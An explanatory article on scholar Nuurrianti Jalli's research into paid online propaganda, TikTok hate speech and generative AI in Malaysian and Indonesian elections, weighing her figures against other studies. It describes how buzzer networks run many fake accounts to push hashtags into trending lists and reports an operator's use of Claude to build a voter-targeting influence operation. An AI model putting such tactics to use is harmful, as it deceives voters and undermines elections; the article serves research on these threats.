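# Nuurrianti Jalli on AI and disinformation in Southeast Asian elections

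## Jalli's career and her research on paid online propagandists

Nuurrianti Jalli is a Malaysian communication scholar who studies political propaganda on social media in Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia and Indonesia. She is an associate professor at Sunway University in Malaysia. Since 2023, much of her public writing has dealt with generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) and how governments should protect elections from its misuse. Earlier, in 2018, she was interviewing people who spread propaganda online for Malaysia's ruling coalition. Their accounts describe how this work was done before generative AI was widely available, which provides a basis for judging what AI has added to elections in the region.

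Jalli received her doctorate in mass communication from Ohio University in 2017, according to a biography published by ACPC. She later taught communication studies at Northern State University in South Dakota and still listed that affiliation on articles in 2023. By May 2024 she was an assistant professor at Oklahoma State University, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Authors’ new book exposes role of disinformation in political dialogue* (2024). Jalli and Jamaluddin's *Fortifying the Ballot* (2024), published that September, also lists her as a visiting fellow at ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, and as an affiliate of the Data and Democracy Research Hub at Monash University Indonesia.

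Jalli most likely moved from Oklahoma State to Sunway in the middle of 2026. Fulcrum, the ISEAS commentary site, listed her at Oklahoma State in May, but in September it listed her as a former fellow and an associate professor at Sunway. A July byline and her profile at the Foresight Institute, a US technology nonprofit, also give her older posts, but the Sunway listing is the newest, so those pages are probably out of date.

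A few terms recur in her work. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false content that people pass on without that intent. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video of a person saying or doing something they did not. Computational propaganda is the use of automation, algorithms and coordinated accounts to manipulate public opinion. "Cybertrooper" in Malaysia and "buzzer" in Indonesia both refer to a person who pushes political messages online in an organised way.

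Writers differ on whether a cybertrooper has to be paid. Jalli defines cybertroopers as paid political cyberarmies in her chapter for Brandt, Ichihara and colleagues' *Disinformation* (2022), a Brookings Institution collection on Asia. A Malaysian research team led by Benjamin Loh also included payment in its definition, according to Astro Awani's *Political will needed to hold cybertroopers accountable, says researcher*. Fulcrum's *Increased Cybertrooper Activity in Malaysia’s State Elections* describes them as only "often paid".

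### How a campaign works

The Malaysian state was an early client of paid online propagandists. Pauline Leong and Loh, whose research appears in Sunway University's *Digital Media and Disinformation in Malaysia*, trace the trade to political bloggers whom the state recruited once it saw that the public was getting its news online. The cybertroopers Jalli interviewed in 2018 worked for Barisan Nasional, the coalition that had governed since independence in 1957 and lost the general election that year. Their job was to improve the image of the prime minister, Najib Razak, who was then embroiled in the 1MDB corruption scandal, and to make voters hate the opposition coalition, Pakatan Harapan. They worked mainly on Facebook and WhatsApp, using inflammatory material about race, religion and the monarchy. Loh's team later concluded that most parties on both sides used cybertroopers, so Jalli's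 interviews cover only one of several employers.

Individuals sometimes hire cybertroopers too. MalaysiaNow's *Ex-aide tells court of cybertroopers paid to back Rosmah* (2020) reports the testimony of a former aide to Rosmah Mansor, Najib's wife. The aide told the High Court that for nearly six years from 2012, Rosmah had paid about 40 cybertroopers to portray her favourably, out of RM100,000 a month. Three of them, well-known bloggers, each received RM5,000 a month.

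*Organisation and funding of social media propaganda*, by Wijayanto and Berenschot, gives the fullest description of what happens after the client pays. It draws on interviews with 78 people in the Indonesian propaganda trade. A coordinator deals with the client, recruits the buzzers and settles the storyline with content creators, who write the memes and hashtags. Each buzzer runs between ten and three hundred anonymous accounts, using several phones and many SIM cards. The buzzer posts from a lead account (the "general's account") and then retweets from the "soldier accounts", partly with scheduling software. If enough buzzers do this at the same hour with the same hashtag, it enters Twitter's list of trending topics, where people who follow none of these accounts will see it. Influencers, who post under their own names to large followings, may join in, some for money.

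In 2019, students protested because the Indonesian government wanted to curb the Corruption Eradication Commission. Within days, the online argument had shifted to whether the commission was full of radical Muslims, under a hashtag that paired its initials with "Taliban". Wijayanto and Berenschot found no indication that this was true. Newspapers wrote about it anyway because it was trending, and the researchers judge that it helped turn opinion in the government's favor.

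Pay is modest at the bottom. One buzzer with 35 accounts made two to three million rupiah a month (A$190 to A$280), a coordinator with 65 accounts under him made 13 million, and an influencer got 20 million for backing a presidential candidate. Malaysian rates look higher. Batam News Asia's *Paid To Provoke* (2026), citing the newspaper Kosmo! Ahad, describes a hierarchy of central coordinators, state chiefs and local operators, with pay of about RM2,000 a month for an ordinary operator and up to RM10,000 at the top. The RM2,000 figure comes second-hand from a single insider.

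Amplification can also drown other people out. Malaysia held its 2018 election on a Wednesday, which made it hard for voters to get back to the towns where they were registered. People used the hashtag #PulangMengundi ("go home to vote") to match those who needed a lift or a fare with those who could help. The Star's *Spambots hijack #PulangMengundi, movement rallies on* (2018) reported at the time that automated accounts had buried the requests under tweets that neither asked for help nor offered it. Jalli describes thousands of accounts adding slogans such as #RespectMYPM ("respect my prime minister"). Such tweets can keep voters from finding help even if they persuade no one.

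### Why local languages help

In Sabah and Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, Jalli's interviewees wrote in indigenous languages. Christian and indigenous groups are the majority there, and many people, especially in Sarawak, resent interference from the peninsula, so a message in English or standard Malay can seem to come from outsiders. One cybertrooper told her that it was no use writing in peninsular Malay for the longhouses of Kapit, a town in Sarawak where people speak Iban, because readers would not feel close to the writer.

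The cybertroopers chose these languages to persuade readers. Jalli herself observes that the posts also escape moderation. She argues that technology companies' analytic tools handle local languages and dialects poorly, so a false post in Iban will probably stay up unless a reader reports it, and that encryption makes tracing posts on WhatsApp almost impossible. Money is part of the reason. ISEAS (2024) notes that effective moderation is expensive in languages other than English, and that platforms earn a lot from misleading political advertisements. Jalli did not measure how many such posts moderators miss, and her evidence on language comes from "a few" interviewees. Still, her explanation is plausible, since a company that employs no Iban readers has to rely on Iban speakers to report false posts.

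The most direct link between paid online propaganda and AI is language. Puma Shen, who wrote on Taiwan for Brandt and colleagues, observed in 2022 that advances in AI already let propagandists produce content in languages they do not know. The Sarawak operation needed writers who spoke Iban. If software can write Iban well enough, a campaign can do without those writers, but platforms will still have too few Iban-speaking moderators.

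### *Misguided Democracy*

Jalli extended the argument to two countries with Ika Idris, a senior lecturer at Monash University Indonesia. Their book, *Misguided Democracy in Malaysia and Indonesia* (Jalli and Idris, 2023), examines how propagandists, state bodies and political factions use social media to mislead the public, and how this affects voting, political debate, social unity and relations between states. *Indonesian Netizens Warned of Participatory Propaganda Ahead of General Elections* (Mahendra, 2024) reports Jalli's conclusion, given at a discussion of the book in Jakarta, that an increasingly authoritarian government had steered democracy in both countries off course.

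At the same event, Idris stressed a different practice, which she calls participatory propaganda. The propagandist supplies memes, stickers and clips that people enjoy reusing, and the audience spreads them without knowing they are part of a campaign. Her example was Indonesian social media during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On this account, many of the people who spread a campaign's material are unpaid and never meet a coordinator.

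Jalli and Idris had earlier compared three hashtags from Malaysia's 2018 election with three from Indonesia's 2019 presidential election in *Fake News and Elections in Two Southeast Asian Nations* (2019). They combined in-depth interviews with social network analysis, which maps the accounts that pass material to one another. They found that ordinary users shared false stories, and that cyber armies employed by the parties also spread them as a deliberate strategy. False content had influenced political discussion "to a certain degree", and people were more likely to see stories that favoured their own party.

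These methods are suited to tracing who spreads what. They provide much weaker evidence for the book's larger claim that propaganda has distorted democracy, because mapping a hashtag does not show how its readers voted. The Malaysian case also gives some reason for caution, since Barisan Nasional lost despite having cybertroopers, bots and decades of control over the older media.

### TikTok as a new channel

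In March 2022, with elections approaching in the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia, Jalli warned in The Conversation's *TikTok is propagandists’ new tool to win elections in Southeast Asia* that paid propagandists would move to TikTok. On Facebook or Twitter, they had to build up followers first. TikTok's "For You" page recommends videos to people who have never heard of the account, so anyone with an engaging clip can reach a large audience. It also shows viewers more videos like those they have watched, which she thought could limit them to one set of narratives and push committed followers towards extremism.

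Platforms can scan uploaded clips with software, but Jalli argued that automated monitoring works less well than human moderators on live streams, which happen in real time. No company could afford enough moderators to watch every stream around the clock, so she proposed that viewers flag violations. But by her own account, TikTok's recommendations gather an audience of sympathisers, who are less likely than other viewers to do so.

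Jalli's examples of political live streams in the article came from the United States and Russia. Russian influencers had been paid to promote the Kremlin's line, and from this she predicted that the same would "highly likely" happen in Southeast Asia. She listed deepfakes among the techniques that might follow. Interaksyon's 2022 republication includes her screenshots and describes them as part of an ongoing study. She later examined TikTok videos from Malaysia's 2022 general election.

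By 2025 she was worried about the opposite problem, the loss of live video. TikTok suspended its live feature in Indonesia during nationwide protests, and in *When TikTok Live Went Dead in Indonesia*, a commentary for Fulcrum, Jalli argued that this made room for misinformation by leaving people with delayed material from X and TikTok itself. Both arguments can be right, because live video is hard to police but is also how people find out what is happening nearby in a crisis.

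### Who pays, and how anyone would know

*Towards the Comparative Study of Domestic Influence Operations* (2026) is the closest check on Jalli's account. Kris Ruijgrok of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues interviewed 78 industry insiders in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand for the study. (Wijayanto and Berenschot's 78 interviewees are a separate group, all from Indonesia.) Ruijgrok and colleagues agree with Jalli that political elites fund these operations and that many operations belong to or work alongside official campaign teams. But they explain how the operations are organised by how elites compete in each country. Indonesian elections revolve around individual candidates, so the teams are fragmented and temporary. In the Philippines, public relations agencies more commonly run the operations, as they do election campaigns. In Thailand, the state is heavily involved in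 both the operations and the campaigns.

That study does not cover Malaysia. If its reasoning applies there, a country with strong party machines should have permanent, layered cybertrooper organisations, which would fit the hierarchy that Batam News Asia describes. "Increasingly authoritarian government" would also be too simple an explanation for Malaysia and Indonesia together. Indonesian cyber troops work for rival politicians and businesspeople as well as for ministers' circles.

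A second difference concerns technique. Ruijgrok, Berenschot and Sastramidjaja (2025), in *Influence Operations 2.0 as an Authoritarian Innovation*, also drawing on 78 interviews in the three countries, report that bots now play a minimal role. Operators prefer fewer accounts with more carefully built personas, and they tend to reframe or sensationalise events where they once published plain falsehoods. The bots Jalli describes date from 2018, so the two accounts may describe different years. The change matters for efforts to defend elections by fact-checking, because a slanted account of a real event leaves a fact-checker little to refute.

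The researchers chose interviews because most of the operation cannot be seen from posts alone. *The Infrastructure of Domestic Influence Operations* (2026), a study of 52 members of Indonesian cyber troops, identifies such troops by secret funding, close coordination and mostly anonymous accounts. An analyst who has only the posts can see that an account is anonymous and can often detect coordination, but cannot see the funding. In September 2025, for example, the news site Malaysiakini exposed a network of coordinated accounts boosting Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim (The Rakyat Post, *Meta Suspends Malaysiakini Facebook Accounts After Cybertrooper Exposé*, 2025). Such coordination is good evidence of organisation, but it does not establish who paid, or whether anyone did.

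Coordinators can say more, because many deal with the funders. But Wijayanto and Berenschot concede that funding mostly remains a matter of gossip, and some of their interviewees could name only "people close to" a minister. Insiders may also exaggerate their importance, and those who agree to talk may not be typical. Documents and sworn testimony are better evidence, but they rarely exist. In *Cybertrooping and the online manipulation of political communication in Malaysia*, Cheong (2020) used 125 pseudonymous emails that gave instructions for social media ahead of the 2013 election. Many were labelled "Online Deployment Strategy". Cheong thought they were probably the first direct evidence of their kind that any researcher had studied.

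Calling an account a cybertrooper because of what it posts is an inference, and often a weak one. The same slogan might come from a hired operator, a supporter who means it, or someone who liked the meme. The Influence Industry Project's *Transformative Working-Class Labor in Indonesia's Political Influence Operations* describes buzzers who work for politicians or religious causes they believe in, so even a proven buzzer may not be motivated mainly by money. Jalli's treatment of #PulangMengundi shows how easy this inference is to make. She captions one tweet as the work of a "suspected bot", while her text attributes the whole flood of tweets to Barisan Nasional's cybertroopers. Her interviews with the coalition's operators make that likely, though she cites no order or payment for this operation.

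## What TikTok videos and monitoring show about Malaysian elections

Malaysia held its 15th general election (GE15) on 19 November 2022, eight months after Jalli predicted that paid propagandists would move to TikTok. It was the first in which 18-year-olds could vote, because a constitutional reform had lowered the voting age from 21 and made registration automatic. Mohamad Jamil writes in *Platforming Threatoric on TikTok* that the reform added about 6.9 million people to the electorate, around 16% of them aged 18 to 20. Politicians courted these voters on TikTok, which had about 4 million users in Malaysia, most of them under 30, according to Arab News' *Hate speech emerges on Malaysian TikTok as political uncertainty drags out*. *Social Media and Malaysia's 2022 Election* argues that livestreams and other video made the campaign more negative, much as Jalli had expected.

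The vote produced Malaysia's first hung parliament. The next government could have come from Pakatan Harapan, Anwar Ibrahim's coalition, which includes the mostly Chinese Democratic Action Party (DAP), or from Perikatan Nasional, a coalition that includes the Islamist party PAS. The outcome was unclear for five days, until Anwar became prime minister on 24 November.

During those days, videos about 13 May 1969 spread on TikTok. Riots broke out between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur on that date, after the DAP and other opposition parties made gains in a general election. SoyaCincau's *Post GE15 TikTok has become a breeding ground for racially charged content* (2022) gives the death toll as 196, but notes that diplomatic sources at the time suggested close to 600. Under the hashtags #13mei and #13mei1969, TikTok users warned that the violence could return if the DAP and its coalition took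 power. A few of them showed weapons.

### Jalli's count

For the conference paper *Disinformation and hate speech* (2024), Jalli searched TikTok for the Malay and English abbreviations of the election, the names of coalitions, parties and leaders, and selected trending hashtags. She found 2,789 videos posted between 1 November and 15 December 2022, cleaned the data, and analysed the 679 videos that had more than 1,000 views. Of these, 373 contained hate speech, which in 264 videos was ethnoreligious and aimed at non-Malays, especially people of Chinese descent.

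Jalli found hate speech in 55% of the TikTok videos she analysed. Of the 373 hateful videos, 264 attacked non-Malays on ethnic or religious grounds, which is 71% of the hateful videos and 39% of all those analysed. Mohamad Jamil cites Jalli as finding that 264 of 373 "GE15-related TikTok videos" targeted ethnic groups, but the 373 were only the hateful ones.

Hate speech in Malay was mostly about non-Malays, while hateful videos in Chinese were about Malays and Islam. Jalli also found attacks based on gender and sexuality. Her article for The Conversation (2023) gives examples. One video told Malay Muslims that their religion forbade them to vote for Pakatan Harapan. Another accused the DAP of sympathising with communism. A third, with over 16,000 views, showed DAP supporters insulting PAS as "stupid Muslim ulama" (religious scholars).

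Jalli defines hate speech broadly in that article, as insulting or demeaning people because of their race, religion, gender or similar traits, or provoking violence against them. Even under this definition, the video about communism looks more like a false claim about a party than hate speech. Jalli does not explain in her summaries of the study how she handled such cases or whether a second person checked her coding.

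Jalli also changed how she described the category. In The Conversation, she wrote that the 373 videos contained "hateful narratives and propaganda". She and Idris then wrote in Monash Lens' *Time ticking for TikTok to review its policy* (2023) that nearly 400 videos contained "black propaganda", which they defined as misleading content meant to confuse the public, shape opinions and damage reputations. They gave the same total of 2,789 videos over the same months, so this is almost certainly the same study. A year after the Conversation article, she described the 373 videos as containing hate speech. Whether a video is hateful is a separate question from whether it is false, so the figure of 373 does not show how much disinformation Jalli found.

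Idris and Jalli classed 97 of the nearly 400 videos, about a quarter, as "astroturfing", in which people taking part in a campaign pose as ordinary citizens acting on their own. This is the hardest of the categories to establish from a video alone.

The 55% describes the videos Jalli collected, not TikTok as a whole. She searched for party names and election terms, which left out the cooking, football and dance videos that fill most people's feeds. She then kept only videos with more than 1,000 views, which raised the hateful share further if angry videos attract more viewers. The search itself would also have favoured hateful videos if the trending hashtags she used included #13mei. However, she could not have collected videos that TikTok had already removed, which may have lowered the share. The study is good evidence that someone following the election on TikTok could easily come across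 ethnic hatred, but it does not measure how often a typical user did.

It is even weaker evidence about votes. Jalli suggested in The Conversation that such content "could potentially impact the outcome of elections", but she did not measure who watched the videos or how they voted. Her sample covers 45 days, 26 of them after polling day, and the 13 May videos mostly appeared once voting was over. They could have frightened people or put pressure on the coalition talks, but they came too late to change many votes.

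Mohamad Jamil's own study helps explain why the videos were effective as threats. She closely examined 60 election videos, a sample not meant to be representative. The speakers seldom argued at length. They relied on ominous or melancholy music, screenshots offered as proof, and replies to other users' comments. TikTok lets anyone reuse the sound from another video, so one frightening soundtrack can set the same mood in many clips. SoyaCincau quotes a Twitter user who found videos with weapons by searching for the sounds they shared. A keyword search would miss any such clip whose caption did not mention politics.

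### The Centre for Independent Journalism's count

The Centre for Independent Journalism (CIJ), a Malaysian group that campaigns for free expression, ran a much larger project with three universities, described in *Social Media Monitoring of Malaysia's 15th General Election* (Hamzah, Naidu and colleagues, 2023). A data company collected posts from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok between 20 October and 26 November 2022, using 544 keywords and a list of politicians, parties, media outlets, agencies and influencers. Trained monitors, mostly university students, then graded each message on a four-level scale.

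| Level | Meaning | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagreement, not offensive | 81,763 |
| 2 | Offensive or discriminatory | 17,656 |
| 3 | Dehumanising or hostile | 105 |
| 4 | Incitement or calls for violence | 39 |

Of CIJ's 99,563 messages, about 18% were at Level 2 or above, and 0.15% were at the two highest levels. Jalli's definition of hate speech includes insults, so the 18% is a fairer comparison for her 55% than the 0.15%. The two counts could both be right despite the remaining gap, because CIJ's messages were mostly comments by ordinary users and posts that mentioned a politician, while Jalli counted videos that had already attracted an audience.

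CIJ also tested whether its monitors agreed with one another. Fifteen of them graded the same samples and scored 0.459 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Hamzah and colleagues called this moderate agreement and considered it good enough. Still, trained monitors often disagreed about how severe a message was, which is a reason to test Jalli's coding in the same way.

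CIJ's numbers are least useful for TikTok. Only 993 of the 99,563 messages came from there, because TikTok gave the collection software limited access. None of these reached Level 3 or 4, but when the monitors searched TikTok by hand, they found 39 posts at those levels, many of them attacks on the DAP. Message counts also don't measure reach. One TikTok video by the PAS president, Abdul Hadi Awang, accusing the DAP of using Malay candidates to win votes, drew almost 2.5 million views, likes, shares and comments, more than any other post in the project.

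Jalli and Jamaluddin later used CIJ's total to show the scale of hateful rhetoric in GE15. They wrote that messages on "common hate speech subjects" nearly doubled to 99,563, from 55,000 in an earlier and longer period. The wording is accurate, but the total includes every message CIJ analysed on race, religion, royalty, gender or migrants, and monitors judged 82% of those inoffensive. The rise also does not show that hate nearly doubled, because the earlier figure came from a pilot CIJ ran before the campaign to test its tool.

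CIJ's findings also complicate Jalli's emphasis on cybertroopers. Hamzah and colleagues attributed 2,623 messages, under 3% of the total, to accounts that looked coordinated or fake, and concluded that these had no significant effect on the debate. Most of the amplification came from ordinary users' comments. The monitors identified suspect accounts by signs such as few followers, recent activation and strange usernames, so they probably missed the more careful operators.

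The 13 May videos may be an exception. CIJ describes them as an apparently well-coordinated and paid effort, and some carried TikTok's "Paid Partnership" label. Saw (2022) reported in *PDRM and MCMC want TikTok to explain sponsored May 13 videos* that the police and the communications regulator, MCMC, wanted answers about sponsored clips. Jalli mentions "alleged cyber troopers" linked to Perikatan Nasional, and CIJ also records allegations that the coalition had hired professionals. The label is good evidence that somebody paid for the videos that carried it, but CIJ could not tell who.

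### What TikTok removed, and when

Jalli has given different figures for how much content TikTok removed. In *Holding Social Media Companies Accountable for Enabling Hate and Disinformation* (2024), she wrote that TikTok removed "thousands" of posts after the government summoned its owner, ByteDance. In *Two Anwars on the Ballot?* (2026), a Fulcrum commentary, she wrote that TikTok removed more than 1,000 videos after the election.

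Both figures are compatible with what the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told reporters on 7 December 2022. In Free Malaysia Today's *Over 1,000 videos banned on TikTok after GE15* (2022), he says TikTok banned more than 800 videos in the last week of the campaign, 175 on polling day and over 1,000 in the week after. Malay Mail's *Communications minister* (2022) gives exact figures of 857 before the election and 1,126 after it, and 130 where Free Malaysia Today has 175. Either way, TikTok banned a little over 2,100 videos, slightly more than half of them after the vote.

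Jalli's 2024 version has a bigger problem with the cause of the removals. Fahmi said that TikTok's own software had blocked the videos automatically, at a time when Malaysia had no cabinet. The busiest week of removals was over before MCMC publicly demanded an explanation on 30 November and before Fahmi met TikTok's representatives on 5 December. The Vibes' *TikTok blocked over 1000 videos post GE15 week* reports that MCMC asked TikTok to take down 202 clips and that TikTok removed 95 for breaking its guidelines. Officials therefore had some influence, but 95 is few compared with the 2,100. Jalli's earlier article in The Conversation, which says TikTok's automated system blocked thousands of videos, fits the dates better.

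Government requests mattered more the following year. Scoop.my's *MCMC, TikTok removed 8,071 posts with racial, religious sentiments over past year* (2024) reports that TikTok removed the 8,071 posts between January 2023 and mid-February 2024 after MCMC flagged them.

Jalli's main complaint was that hateful videos stayed up, and she had direct evidence of this. Several of her examples were still public on 15 March 2023, and she and Idris found some of the propaganda videos on TikTok that June. One video that stayed up was in standard Malay, so a shortage of moderators who read less common languages cannot fully explain the problem. Nobody has published the number of hateful videos that TikTok missed, so its success rate cannot be calculated from the removals.

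### What AI has added since

The clearest use of AI in GE15 was TikTok's moderation software. Jalli writes in her 2026 Fulcrum commentary that there is no evidence that generative AI drove the 13 May content. This is unsurprising, since ChatGPT came out eleven days after polling day. The election is therefore a baseline for what people with phones, a shared soundtrack and perhaps a sponsor could do without generative AI, which was to produce a national scare.

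In September 2024, Jalli and Jamaluddin still saw "no strong indication" of widespread AI use in Malaysian campaigning, but they thought it highly likely in the near future. They expected AI to produce convincing falsehoods faster than fact-checkers could handle them. They also expected micro-targeting, in which a campaign uses voter data to tailor its messages to the weaknesses of particular groups.

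On 18 July 2026, Prime Minister Anwar launched PMX AI, a digital double that looks and sounds like him and answers questions on WhatsApp. The company Zetrix AI built it as an initiative of his party, PKR, and trained it on his speeches, writings and policy record. Anwar endorses it and presents it as AI, so it is not a deepfake in the usual sense. Jalli objects that it mixes public service with party politics. It helps people use government services, and it also gathers voters' sentiment. A party could use such information for the targeting she warned about in 2024, though she does not report that PKR has done so.

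She also mentions recent deepfakes that impersonated Anwar and the king, Sultan Ibrahim. To show that such deception is profitable, she cites Malaysia's losses from online scams, which rose from RM1.57 billion in 2024 to RM2.97 billion in 2025. She acknowledges that these figures do not count deepfakes separately. They are evidence of a large fraud industry but provide little evidence about elections.

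A more telling case became public that September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation targeting Malaysian voters, one of several that the company, which makes the AI model Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operator used Claude to build a voter-targeting system covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies and unsuccessfully sought a contract with MCMC, according to CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports about 1,000 fake accounts on X, a fabricated news outlet, and a link to a technology company in Istanbul that offered paid influence services. Vila Camino's *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (2026) also reports a YouTube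 channel. Koh's *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds* (2026) describes the company's product as a tool for "political ops".

At the rates Wijayanto and Berenschot found among Indonesian buzzers, between four and a hundred people could run a thousand accounts without generative AI, so the number of accounts is less remarkable than it sounds. AI may change how many people a campaign needs and how easily a company abroad can offer the service. The work did not require Anthropic's strongest systems. Apart from one unrelated case, the operations in Anthropic's report used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Fable or Mythos classes.

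This bears out Jalli and Jamaluddin's 2024 forecast that AI would enter Malaysian campaigns, but only partly supports their forecast about targeting. Sorting voters by constituency is coarser than finding the vulnerabilities of small groups, and building such a system does not show that it persuades anyone. In July 2026 Jalli predicted more specifically that AI could speed up ethnoreligious campaigns by producing material for Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and English audiences at once. Testing that prediction would require analysing what the fake accounts posted, in which languages, and who read it.

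Jalli started from posts that viewers could see, whereas an AI company such as Anthropic can see some of the work that goes into an operation before anything is posted. But the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its disclosure as its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such operations are in Malaysia.

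A link to a seller does not identify the buyer either. Barisan Nasional, whose cybertroopers Jalli interviewed in 2018, joined the calls for an investigation. MCMC began a review, and in November the Malaysian government was still asking Anthropic for information, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026).

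## What a voter survey and campaign cases show about AI in Indonesia's 2024 election

Indonesia elected a president on 14 February 2024, fifteen months after Malaysia's GE15. By then campaigns had cheap tools for cloning a voice or turning a politician into a cartoon. The candidates were Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former special forces commander with a record of alleged human rights abuses; Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta; and Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java. Prabowo, who had lost the two previous elections, won by a landslide. For Indonesia, unlike Malaysia, Jalli had a survey that asked voters whether they believed particular fakes.

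### What Jalli expected

In April 2023, in another article for The Conversation, Jalli expected Indonesia to repeat Malaysia's experience. She thought organised "cyberarmies" would use fake accounts to spread ethnoreligious propaganda on TikTok, and that this could end in violence, as it had after Indonesia's 2019 election. She had already found one example, a January 2023 video suggesting that Anies, whom Islamist hardliners had once backed, had converted to Christianity. It was still on TikTok in April. She did not list generative AI among the threats, and mentioned AI only as something TikTok should improve to detect propaganda.

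By November she was writing about AI itself, and in *Artificial Intelligence, Disinformation, and the 2024 Indonesian Elections*, an article for The Diplomat, she urged Indonesia to develop ways to guard against political manipulation with AI. Shortly before the vote, she told a podcast from The Conversation (2024) that fact-checkers were worried about falling behind, because journalists debunk a hoax after it has gone viral and millions of people have watched it.

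Jalli was right about the tools, but the tone of the campaign surprised her. In Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, she and the economist Maria Monica Wihardja wrote that the election was "perhaps less about" identity politics, hate speech and slander than earlier ones, and more about subtle manipulation. Ika Ningtyas, who coordinates fact-checking at the Indonesian news organisation Tempo, similarly told Rappler (2024) that hate speech was still present but the candidates mostly wanted to look like tolerant leaders. Buzzers took part, as Jalli had expected. Sastramidjaja and Alauddin's *Strategies of seduction on social media* describes a contest in which official campaigning, real support and buzzer tactics were hard to tell apart.

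### The fakes and the cartoons

The first of the well-known deepfakes showed Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic. He had actually spoken in Indonesian, at the defence ministry, and someone used AI to change the language. Jalli explained on the podcast that people in a Muslim-majority country see fluent Arabic as the mark of a good Muslim leader, so the clip could improve a candidate's image. This is unusual for disinformation, and it gives the person misrepresented little reason to complain.

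The second was an attack on Anies. A recording that spread in January 2024 made him look like the puppet of Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party, which backed Anies. In the recording, Paloh appeared to scold him.

The third recreated Suharto, the dictator who ruled Indonesia for 32 years and died in 2008. He introduced himself as the second president and invited people to vote for Golkar, his old party. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* reports that Golkar's deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted the video in early January and that it drew at least 4.5 million views. Jalli and Wihardja thought the video was meant more to carry a message than to deceive, though some users of X called it a lie. Golkar was probably trying to borrow Suharto's authority, since it openly posted a speech by a famous dead man.

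Prabowo's campaign used Midjourney, an American image generator, to draw him as a chubby-cheeked figure who made finger hearts and cradled his cat. The cartoons made no factual claim. Supporters called him *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly. The Star's *Generative AI faces major test in election* (2024), a Reuters report, describes the cartoon on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers, and in TikTok posts whose shared hashtag had some 19 billion views. It quotes a 19-year-old shopkeeper who planned to vote for Prabowo and said his being *gemoy* was "the main reason."

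Ningtyas calls the cartoons information manipulation, meant to draw attention away from Prabowo's past and from accusations of nepotism. That may well have been the aim, but the cartoons were not disinformation in the sense used here, since nobody was supposed to think that Prabowo looked like that. Fact-checkers can establish that he did not give a speech in Arabic, but they have no equivalent way to correct a cartoon that makes him look kind.

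Other uses of AI were less visible to voters. A consultant, Yose Rizal, told Reuters that he had sold his app, Pemilu.AI, to 700 legislative candidates, though Reuters could not confirm the sales. The app combined demographic data with material from social media and news sites, then used OpenAI's models to write speeches and slogans for a constituency. Candidates chose how they wanted to come across, and the most popular choices were "humble" and "religious".

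Midjourney and OpenAI prohibited political campaigning with their tools. Nine senior campaign staff told Reuters that many of the AI tools used in the election ran on OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI said its initial review had found "no evidence" of this. The bans evidently did little to stop Prabowo's campaign, whose Midjourney avatar appeared across the country.

### The election commission stood back

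The KPU, Indonesia's General Elections Commission, decided early not to regulate AI. *KPU won’t regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies* (Suhenda, 2023) reports that the commission said in June 2023 that the technology was beyond its remit and that campaigns could use it as long as they obeyed existing laws. Its guidelines for online campaigning prohibited hate speech, defamation and false information, but Rumah Pemilu (2025), an Indonesian site on elections, notes that existing regulations did not specifically address AI. In December 2023 the communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics, but it was only advisory.

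Two days after the vote, Karryl Sagun-Trajano and Jalli criticised this "hands-off stance" in *AI and Elections* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. They argued that the stance had left voters to separate facts from fakes on their own.

The older laws also had a gap. The 2017 election law bars candidates from attacking an opponent, but officials can apply it to an AI-made smear only if they prove that the people behind it had direct links to a campaign team, according to a CNA report republished by APSN (2024). Such proof is as hard to get for a deepfake as for a buzzer's post. The ban on attacks would not have covered the Arabic video anyway, because the video flattered its subject.

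### What the survey asked

The evidence on how voters responded comes from a survey by ISEAS and Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI), an Indonesian polling institute. Jalli and Wihardja call the survey "our research" in their commentary, but Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) provide the detailed analysis in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*.

Interviewers spoke face to face with 2,020 voters in 34 provinces from 17 to 27 November 2023, just before the official campaign, and interviewed 1,919 of them again from 2 to 9 February 2024. The sample was random and matched the population in sex, age, religion, ethnicity and place.

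In the second round, interviewers played the Paloh and Arabic clips to everyone. They asked each person whether they had seen the clip before, and then whether the conversation or speech "really took place". People could answer "Yes, it did happen" or "Doubtful", or say they didn't know.

| Clip | Had seen or heard it before | Believed it happened | Doubtful | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
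| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |

Jalli and Wihardja add that 14.5% believed the Suharto speech was authentic.

More respondents believed the Arabic video (28.2%) than had seen it before the interview (18.6%), so at least a third of the believers first saw it when an interviewer played it to them. The 28.2% therefore shows how convincing the clip was when people were shown it, not the share of voters it fooled during the campaign, which cannot exceed 18.6% and is probably much lower. Muhtadi and Wihardja do not say how many of the people who had already seen a clip believed it.

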